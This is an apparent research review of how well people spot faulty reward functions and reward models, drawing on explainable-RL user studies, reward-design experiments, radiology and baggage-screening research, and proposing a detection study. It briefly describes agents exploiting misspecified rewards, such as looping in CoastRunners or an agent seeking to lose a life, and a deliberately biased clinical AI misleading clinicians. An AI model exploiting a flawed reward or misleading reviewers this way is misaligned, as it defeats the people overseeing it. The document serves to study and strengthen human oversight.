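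Only the group with both displays scored clearly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the evidence was stronger for reward bars (p = 0.012) than for saliency maps (p = 0.086). People also seemed to learn different things from the two displays. Most of those who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score had seen the bars, while most of those who noticed that it behaved differently when about to die had seen the maps.

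But having both displays sometimes made people's predictions worse. At three of the 14 points, the group with both was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Reviewers who are given every available picture may have the same problem.

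### Showing what the agent would have done instead

Later researchers tried to make an agent's preferences clearer by showing alternatives. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway. All three lost 3 points for a collision and earned points for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane, but in different proportions. For example, one agent earned 3, 1 and 8 points respectively, and another earned 5, 8 and 1.

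The videos show the agent's car and a red rectangle that splits off from it. The rectangle follows the course the car would have taken if the agent had taken its second-choice action and then carried on as usual. Participants watched four such scenes for each agent and judged which of two reward types the agent prioritised. Each person saw one type of explanation in the first study and all three in the second.

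| What people saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

People did clearly better with both explanations than with either alone. In the second study they always saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their results, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same figure. Even with both explanations, people got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

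Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to accuracy. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last. In the first, participants who saw only the clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7) but had the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction weren't statistically clear. Confidence was similar across the explanations, around 4 out of 5.

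The choice of scenes also affected how well people did. Amitai and colleagues normally picked scenes where the alternative would have left the car in a much better or worse position. When they instead sampled typical moments of driving, people did worse than chance on the less informative ones unless they had both explanations. Reviewers who look at random frames may therefore learn little, and software that picks out important frames relies on the agent's own estimates to do so.

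This work followed two earlier attempts to add explanations to short clips of an agent. Huber and colleagues added saliency maps in 2021, and Septon and colleagues added reward bars in 2023. In the 2023 study, people saw two agents trained on different rewards and chose the one they thought was better. According to Amitai and colleagues, the reward bars improved people's performance, and the saliency maps were less helpful.

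In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber and colleagues altered images of a game just enough to make the agent choose a different action. They applied this method to Pac-Man agents with different priorities, including one that avoided ghosts and one that chased blue ghosts, and asked people to pick the two sources of reward that mattered most to each agent. Towers and colleagues report that people did poorly but felt confident in their own study, this one and the one by Septon and colleagues. In a later comparison, *RACCER* (2023), people who saw images from Huber and colleagues' method were 70.94% accurate on questions about an agent's behaviour. Those questions tested a different skill, since someone can predict an agent's next move without knowing which reward led to it.

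### Reading the reward function directly

People did far better when they saw the reward function itself. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 lay people a table of rewards and asked which of three videos matched it. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. Each table had rows and columns for six or seven facts and four or five actions. A typical entry gave 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase. Participants first watched a demonstration of how the points added up.

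Participants chose the right video 91% of the time (41 of 45 answers). Guessing would have given 33%. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew it about 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 37% for Towers and colleagues' videos and 13% for their reward plots.

The tasks were very different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the display. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that they used simple, predictable environments where the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. Their experiments therefore leave out looping faults like the one in CoastRunners, which are also the hardest to see in a list of separate rewards.

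Reading a reward function was also much easier than writing one. Rani and colleagues showed 15 other people a video and asked them to fill in a table that would produce the same behaviour. Of these tables, 53% were wrong, and a further 9% allowed the intended behaviour but also other behaviour that scored just as well. Some of that 9% would also count as misspecified under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition.

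In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah planned experiments on how the size of a reward function affects people's understanding of it, partly because people who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding should be able to teach it better. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the results. As the number of features in the reward function rose, people understood it less and found the task more demanding. Showing people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity tested, though complete or nearly complete information increased the workload. Abstractions, which replace the details with something simpler, were the next most effective approach. They also reduced the workload and got better ratings when the reward function was complex.

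These results support showing reviewers the reward itself where possible, but a neural network that scores camera images has no short table of rewards to show them.

### Experts who misjudged their own rewards

Even a reward function with four numbers can mislead people who know the field. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

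Participants could train agents on their rewards, watch the results and try again, and each had to train at least three agents. Yet 53% submitted a reward function that failed in at least some layouts, meaning that the best policy for it did worse at avoiding hunger than the best policy for the true measure. In the easier layouts, with food and water close together, 25 of the 30 reward functions worked. Only 14 worked when food and water were in opposite corners, as far apart as possible. So at least 11 people wrote a reward function whose fault appeared only in some layouts, and someone who watched their agents in an easy layout would have seen nothing wrong.

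Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked and traced most of the explicit mistakes to one habit. They found that 83% of participants set the rewards by ranking how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. This produced the following reward function:

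| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy for this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever. In a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent at the water earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the tenth, an average of about 0.17 per step. In the smaller grid, food can be nine steps away. Even if the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way, 10 × 1 while eating, and 9 × −1 walking back thirsty. This comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, less than it earns by staying at the water.

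On a heatmap, this reward function would look reasonable at first glance, because the best state would be the strongest blue and the worst the strongest red. A careful reviewer might ask why being hungry can earn more than having just eaten. But a reviewer who reads the colours as a ranking of states, which is how these participants chose their numbers, would probably approve it. The participants were designing rewards, not reviewing them, and people may be more critical of someone else's work. However, the participants had more information than a reviewer with a heatmap, because they could also watch trained agents.

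### Beliefs about how the environment works

Reviewers also need to understand the environment to predict what a reward function will lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested 211 people, mostly students, to see how much beliefs about the environment matter. Participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. In the researchers' version of the task, each step subtracts 1 point, the cookie adds 10 and a hole subtracts 100.

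The best route depends on whether the ground is stable or slippery, although the reward function is the same in both cases. On stable ground, the elf should walk straight past the holes. On slippery ground, an elf moving from a square next to a hole slips towards it one time in three. The expected loss is about 33 points, so a long detour is better.

The researchers told half the participants that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery, then asked them to choose between routes for an elf, correct a route, or block it with obstacles. In all three tasks, people who believed the ground was slippery favoured more cautious routes. The reported estimates add up to a shift of about one standard deviation. People's ratings of how likely the elf was to slip accounted for between a third and just over half of this shift, and the rest may partly reflect people doing what they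 thought the instructions called for.

Shaheen and colleagues studied how people give feedback, not how they read pictures of rewards, and their instructions were much blunter than most real misunderstandings. But their result gives some experimental support to Mechergui and Sreedharan's example of the supervisor who mixes up two switches. A reviewer who wrongly believes the ground is stable would expect the elf to take the short route. If the agent's reward function produced long detours, the reviewer might look for a nonexistent fault in it. A developer could reduce this risk by telling reviewers how the environment works and checking that they understand.

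### A score based on whole runs

One way to help people with both the adding up and the environment is to compare complete runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert ranks a set of recorded runs from best to worst, and the software ranks the same runs by their discounted total reward. With no ties, the score is

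(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In their example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this policy above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash. The reward function matches people's preferences on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The three rewards look sensible on their own, and the disagreement appears only when one compares the average rewards.

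The score also stays the same under potential shaping, as long as the compared runs have the same starting conditions. This avoids the false alarm in the corridor example, where harmless shaping turned the goal red.

To test the score, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. Many of the options came from Booth and colleagues' participants, and the researchers deliberately included some that ranked states by immediate reward. With only the reward functions, the practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. With the score, accuracy rose to 93%.

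A third condition added a plot with lines connecting each run's place in the expert's ranking to its place in the reward function's ranking. This plot is closer to a visual summary of a reward function than most displays in these experiments. Accuracy was 95%, probably one more correct choice out of 44. Most participants liked this version best, and one said it showed exactly which runs were out of order. But accuracy had little room left to improve, and the plot never appeared without the score, so the experiment can't show how much the plot would help on its own.

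The 93% figure also reflects human judgement less than it seems to, because a participant could get the right answer by picking the higher number without looking at the reward function. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true performance measure, so the score was based on reliable information that a developer might lack. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if the runs cover only some situations, the score may not reflect a fault in the others.

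In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners a harder task. They asked 11 people with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All 11 could see pairs of clips, which one an expert preferred, and the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score.

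The researchers then trained agents on the final reward functions. On average, agents landed on the target pad 63% of the time with rewards from the group that saw the score, and 20% of the time with rewards from the five people who didn't. The standard error for the smaller group was also 20 percentage points, which implies that four of the five reward functions almost never produced a landing and one almost always did. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, experienced people who could check each pair themselves mostly failed without a summary score.

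### Faults that nobody listed

Most of these experiments showed people explanations of trained agents, not pictures of reward models. These explanations can look odd even when the reward is sound, as Anderson and colleagues' reward bars did. They can also look normal when the reward is flawed, because an agent may ignore part of its reward function. The experiments that showed the reward itself mostly used functions small enough to write out in full.

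Participants who choose from a list are also given much of what a reviewer would have to discover. Towers and colleagues' participants saw Lose a Life among the options every time, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that an agent might be trying to die. Without that option, they would have had to choose one of the sensible goals, as they did in 55 of 100 answers about the videos even when the right one was available. A reviewer of a real reward model who has only the intended goal in mind is in much the same position as a participant without that option.

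Anderson and colleagues ended their experiment with an open-ended question, and the answers give a rough idea of how often people mention a fault without being prompted. Eight participants pointed out that the agent predicted exaggerated losses from friendly damage. All eight were among the roughly half of the 124 participants who saw the reward bars, so about one in eight of that group reported the fault, after up to two hours with the game and 14 sets of bars.

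This probably underestimates what reviewers could do, because nobody asked the participants to look for faults, and some may have noticed the odd bars without writing about them. Asking directly would probably have produced more reports but also more false alarms, which the experiment could not have counted because it had no agent without a fault. The fault came from the training algorithm, so a picture of the reward function itself would not have shown it.

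## What professional image readers miss

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners search images for rare problems, as reward reviewers do. Researchers have studied both professions for decades and can check their answers against known cancers or bags with known contents, but nobody has kept a similarly long record of how well people review reward functions. Even trained readers miss many problems, especially when the problems are rare or unlike what they are looking for. In the trial closest to reward review, heatmaps did very little to keep a biased AI model from misleading clinicians.

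### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this experiment and says the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. Half showed a cancer, and the other half came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the workload from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine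 months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory.

| Setting | Prevalence of cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed at work could be seen. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

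The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder with real patients than in an experiment. But the radiologists may have been unusually careful in the laboratory because they knew researchers would check every answer.

A particular type of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. Mitroff and Biggs studied how rarity affects detection using data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for 78 illegal items in X-rayed bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

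This is probably the more relevant result for reward review, because any specific fault, such as a reward for braking when a dashboard light is on, could be extremely rare even if faulty reward functions in general are not. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the experienced people submitted a reward function that failed in some layouts.

### A stricter criterion or weaker discrimination

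Readers can miss more faults because they start to require stronger evidence before flagging a case, which also reduces false alarms, or because they become worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones. A developer could counter the first problem by asking reviewers to flag more cases, but this would not make them better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

Much of the evidence suggests that rare targets shift people's decision criterion, which is how readily they report a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, hit rates and false alarm rates both fall, and people decide more quickly that there is no target. Evans and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not affect how well radiologists distinguished diseased cases from healthy ones, as measured by AUROC.

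The mammogram results are less clear. A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate to standard deviations on a normal curve. For the radiologists, d′ comes to about 1.37 at work and 1.79 in the laboratory, so by this calculation they were less discriminating at work as well as stricter. A stricter criterion alone would have cut their false alarms at work to about 10%, or 5 of the 50 healthy cases instead of 10. With so few cases, the split between the two causes is very uncertain.

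People look at fewer objects when targets are rare, which could weaken discrimination because they can't judge a fault they haven't looked at. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people also stop paying attention. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else.

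In most of the researchers' analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Participants reported their own mind wandering, and the researchers didn't control when it happened, so the study can't prove that it caused the misses. If mind wandering did cause them, reviewers would do better to inspect a few reward models attentively than to go through hundreds of maps in one sitting.

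### Remedies for the prevalence effect

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. These bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the benefit may have come from people becoming more willing to report a target.

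Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later experiment with a similar result. Newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags, and weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried scattering the extra targets through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. About half of them also saw 50 "probes" mixed in, which always contained a T and revealed its position after the student answered. The others had a burst of extra trials instead. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts. False alarms didn't increase noticeably, but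 they were so rare (below 2.2%) that a small change would have been hard to detect.

The probes were less useful when participants had to search for two targets, a T and an O. If every probe contained a T, people found more of the other Ts but no more Os. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, people without probes missed 17.8% of targets without ever looking at them. Probes reduced this to 12.5%, mainly by drawing people's eyes towards shapes like the most common one in the probes.

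Many airports already use a version of this method, projecting fake weapons into images of real luggage. A developer could similarly slip reward models with planted faults into the set that reviewers check. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that this would help reviewers find more faults like the planted ones, but not new types of fault.

Their review of earlier work includes many failed attempts to eliminate the effect. It persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, showed them half of the display at a time, or told them which areas they hadn't looked at yet. It did disappear when people were told to pick the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether there was one. But this method produces a false alarm whenever there is no target, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target.

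That instruction could still work for reward review if false alarms are easy to check. A reviewer could name the most suspicious part of every attribution map, and the developer could then alter that part of the input and see how the reward changes.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for finding rare targets also made them faster and more accurate at detecting them, although prevalence still affected their performance more than payment did.

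### Second readers and training

In double reading, two people examine the same image. If each misses 30% of cancers and their misses are independent, both will miss 9%. But if a flag from either reader counts, a false alarm rate of 20% rises to 36%. Real readers tend to overlook some of the same cases, so the actual gain in detection will be smaller.

Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment in which double reading reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials, known cases inserted into the workload, did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The mammogram study provides indirect support for a second reader, because at least one reader in the laboratory found each cancer that a colleague had missed at work. However, cancer was common in the laboratory, which also helped those readers.

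Training improves detection too, but the benefit can be narrow. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 young adults learned to spot knives in X-rayed luggage. They became more efficient, but their improvement didn't carry over to knives of different sizes.

*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes the opposite approach, in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless items. They could then search effectively for threats by looking for whatever didn't belong. This approach seems better suited to reward review, where nobody can list all the possible faults in advance. Reviewers could study pictures of sound reward functions for the same task, though they would need to see a wide range because potential shaping can change how a reward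 function looks without changing which policies are optimal.

### After the first fault

Readers who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss another, an effect that radiologists call satisfaction of search. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that this effect may account for up to a third of certain radiology errors. Possible explanations are that readers stop searching too early, that they start looking for more of the same type of abnormality, or that the first abnormality takes up attention and memory they need to find the second.

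Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested whether people stop searching too early once they have found one target. They hid faint faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each of the main scenes had three versions, which differed only in whether they contained an easy face, a hard face or both. Both the 60 lay people and a smaller group of radiologists missed the hard face more often when the easy one was also there. The effect was strongest in those who stopped soonest after finding the easy face. Participants had to average 30 seconds per picture, so the results may differ when people have more time.

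The size of the effect is in some doubt. In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) show that the usual way of calculating the effect is biased and can show an effect where there is none. After they corrected for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of their own datasets.

Reward models can easily have more than one fault, so a reviewer who finds one could miss another. In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, which Adamo and colleagues describe, the search ended as soon as people found one target, and the same display came back later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been alone. A developer could similarly repair the first fault and then have someone review the new reward model from the beginning. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends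 that radiologists systematically survey the whole image before they concentrate on the main finding.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the radiologists didn't mention it, even though they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

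This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on another task. Unlike many of the students who missed the gorilla in Yanai and Lercher's data, these radiologists had the picture in front of them. Expertise may have helped slightly, since *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* also reports that none of the novices in the lung experiment noticed the gorilla. But the gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so anyone looking for bright spots could easily ignore it.

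A radiologist could reasonably ignore a gorilla because it has no medical significance. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified five papers on the effect in radiology, and some of these used unexpected objects that were clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass.

*How did I miss that?* studied a milder version of the problem, in which people knew what else might appear. They searched for specific objects and for anything from certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. Reviewers who have to check the goal square of a heatmap and also report anything else unusual have a similar pair of tasks. They might do better if they did the open-ended search separately.

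### Clinicians and a biased AI

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise when an AI model is misleading them. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

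Participants assessed two patients without AI to establish their baseline accuracy, then six with an AI model's predictions. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, the predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. 226 randomly selected clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

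The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The changes in accuracy in the table come from The Hospitalist.

| Help from AI | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
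|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | 64% |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost, and Healthcare Dive notes that this improvement was not statistically significant. Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, so the bias caused about one extra mistake per clinician, and the heatmaps prevented about one mistake for every five clinicians. These are averages, so the heatmaps could still have protected a few people. Without heatmaps, the loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, and the heatmaps did little to prevent this.

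Jabbour told *The Hospitalist* that the team chose explanations they considered obvious, in which the model focused entirely on irrelevant areas, and expected participants to notice. The result is therefore strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

The clinician study doesn't show how often people detect faulty models, because the researchers measured diagnoses. A clinician could have noticed that a heatmap looked odd and still let the prediction influence the diagnosis. In the wolf experiment, which asked students about the classifier itself, nearly all of them noticed the shortcut. Reviewers whose only job is to judge the model should do better than clinicians who are busy with a patient. The clinicians in the study also weren't radiologists, and they answered an online survey instead of treating real patients.

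A newer experiment suggests that heatmaps add little to AI advice even when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase, 0.8 percentage points, was not statistically significant. The conditions came one after another, so practice may also have raised their accuracy.

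The same review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for understandability and trust. A survey can't show whether that trust was justified, and the Jabbour trial is a good reason to want evidence that it was.

### How reward review differs

Radiologists have several advantages over people who review reward functions. Those in the mammogram study had 5 to 30 years of experience. Radiologists can also learn from biopsies and later scans whether they were right, and they largely agree on what a tumour looks like. A reviewer of reward functions may never learn which faults they missed, and the same heatmap can be sound in one environment and faulty in another. So it would be optimistic to expect reviewers to find 70% of faults, the share of cancers that radiologists found during normal work.

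On the other hand, reviewers can look at the same reward model many times. Suppose a spurious feature appears in 2% of images, and a reviewer looks at attribution maps for 100 random images. A reviewer who recognises the fault 70% of the time when the feature appears has about a 76% chance of catching it at least once. At 88%, the rate in the mammogram laboratory, that chance rises only to about 83%. The prevalence effect is therefore less damaging here than in cancer screening, where a tumour may be visible in only a few views.

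This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is reasonable for lapses of attention but not for mistaken beliefs. A reviewer who thinks that a braking system should attend to the brake light will probably approve that behavior in every image.

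## How to measure reviewers' detection rates

None of these experiments measured both how often people flag faulty reward models from pictures and how often they wrongly flag sound ones. Measuring both would require reward models with known faults, a clear rule for what counts as a fault, and reviewers who give a verdict on each model. It would also require many models and many reviewers, which is probably the most expensive requirement.

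### Building faulty and sound models

The researchers would need simulated environments where they know the true reward function, because otherwise they couldn't tell which models are faulty. They could train reward models in matched pairs, with the same network, the same amount of data and the same random starting weights, so that only the fault differs. In the braking example, the dashboard light would accompany braking in one model's training data and come on at random in the other's. Without matching, reviewers might learn to recognise faulty models by something irrelevant, such as noisier heatmaps.

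Changing only the suspected feature can confirm that the faulty model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues did this for classifiers by counting how many images switched to another class. A reward model outputs a number instead of a class, so a reasonable equivalent is to count how often adding the feature reverses which of two clips the model scores higher.

But an intervention can't show whether the fault matters. Michaud and colleagues' gridworld reward model relied on a shortcut, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the correct reward. The researchers therefore also need to train policies on every reward model and measure the policies' true return. They could use the procedure from Muslimani and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, which trained agents on each reward function from five random starting points, took five versions of each policy from late in training,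 and ran each version five times, for 125 runs per reward function. Using several starting points helps distinguish a faulty reward from a training run that failed by chance.

Muslimani and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that people who judge rewards by watching trained agents can end up with rewards that suit only one algorithm or one version of the environment. Whether a reward model passes the policy test could also depend on the algorithm or environment used, so the researchers should use at least two training algorithms and several layouts.

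The severity of a fault is the share of true return that it costs:

severity = (return with sound model − return with faulty model) / (return with sound model − return of a random policy)

If the sound model's policy earns 80, the faulty model's policy 35 and a random policy 20, the severity is 45/60, or 75%. The baseline is the matched sound model's policy rather than a policy trained on the true reward, because learned rewards often produce worse policies even without a planted fault. Severity scores let the researchers report whether reviewers miss mainly trivial faults or serious ones.

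### What counts as a fault

The researchers should define misspecification before they collect any data. A reward model that differs from the true reward only by potential shaping should count as sound, since shaping never changes which policies are best. It is harder to classify a model with a shortcut that does no harm in the test environments but would cause trouble elsewhere. One workable rule is to call a model faulty if optimizing it loses more than 10% of the true return in any environment on a list drawn up in advance. Other models that deviate from the true reward without breaking this rule could form a separate group, because a reviewer who flags one isn't clearly wrong.

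The study should include some sound reward models whose heatmaps look odd. Shaping and noise can distort the heatmap of a sound reward, much as Zhang and colleagues found that blur distorts attribution maps for correct predictions. If every sound model had a tidy heatmap, reviewers could score well by flagging anything untidy, and their false alarm rate would be misleadingly low.

### What each group of reviewers sees

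All reviewers should get the same description of the task, the environment and the intended behaviour, along with the model's rewards for a few recorded steps. Without these steps, the group that gets no picture could only guess. Each group then gets one of four displays.

| Display | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| No picture | Shows how many faults people find from the recorded steps alone |
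| Picture from an unrelated model | Shows whether any picture changes people's verdicts, whatever it depicts |
| Real picture | Shows what the picture itself adds |
| Numerical check, no picture | Shows whether a cheaper or more accurate alternative exists |

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends that every study include a group that gets no explanations, to check whether people's performance is close to random. Showing people an unrelated picture is a stricter control, like the maps that Colin and colleagues computed without the classifier. Those maps made little difference, but Fel suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that some features of a trained model looked helpful but were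 counterproductive when people used them.

The numerical check could be the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of recorded runs with an expert's. For a fair test, a person has to produce the expert ranking, because a real developer wouldn't have the true reward to derive it from. In the Lunar Lander study, one of the researchers produced the ranking by comparing 148 pairs of clips by hand. The detection study should also record which reward functions would be rejected by applying a fixed cut-off to the coefficient alone, because reviewers who only copy the number add nothing to the check.

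Within each display, half the reviewers would get a warning about the type of fault and half would not, as in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. This makes eight groups, so the study needs 240 people at 30 reviewers per group. If there are 200 models and each person reviews 40 of them, every model gets six verdicts per group. About 10% of the models should be faulty rather than half, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

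### The reviewers' tasks

For each model, reviewers would say whether it is faulty, rate their confidence and describe what is wrong. The description matters because a reviewer can flag a faulty model for the wrong reason, such as flagging the braking model because the road looks too pale. Statisticians sometimes call this a Type III error, as Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) note in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*. The researchers could report one hit rate for all flags on faulty models and another for only those flags with a correct description. Someone who doesn't know which group each reviewer was in should mark the descriptions.

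Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. They describe several tasks for debugging agents:

- Predicting the agent's next action is easy to score, but people may guess correctly, and a single action reveals little about a long run.
- Picking the agent's goal from a list is also easy to score, but the researchers must train an agent for every goal.
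- Identifying a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action is easy to verify, though finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation.
- The time people take to answer is simple to record but very noisy.

Besides asking reviewers for a verdict, it is probably most useful to ask them to predict what an agent trained on the reward would do, because this tests whether they understand the consequences of what they see. The goal list is less suitable for blinded reviewers because it would reveal the fault, as "Lose a Life" did in Towers and colleagues' experiment.

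The study also needs a way to exclude people who aren't trying. Li and colleagues gave each participant two very easy items and dropped the 11 of 454 people who failed both. The equivalent here would be a reward model with an obvious fault, such as having the sign of every reward reversed. These models shouldn't count towards the hit rate.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose reviewers flag 70% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones, the same rates as the radiologists at work, so their sensitivity (d′) is also about 1.37. It measures how far apart faulty and sound models are in the reviewers' eyes, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies these measures to language models, also gives the formula for the criterion:

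c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here c is about 0.16. A positive value means reviewers are somewhat reluctant to flag, and a negative one means they flag readily. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound models.

The distinction is especially useful for judging the effect of a warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI overseers, which might become worse at catching errors when they see a convincing record of someone's work, or might just reject more of everything. If a warning raises the hit rate from 70% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 20% to about 30%, d′ stays at about 1.37, because reviewers have become stricter with every model but no better at telling flawed models from sound ones.

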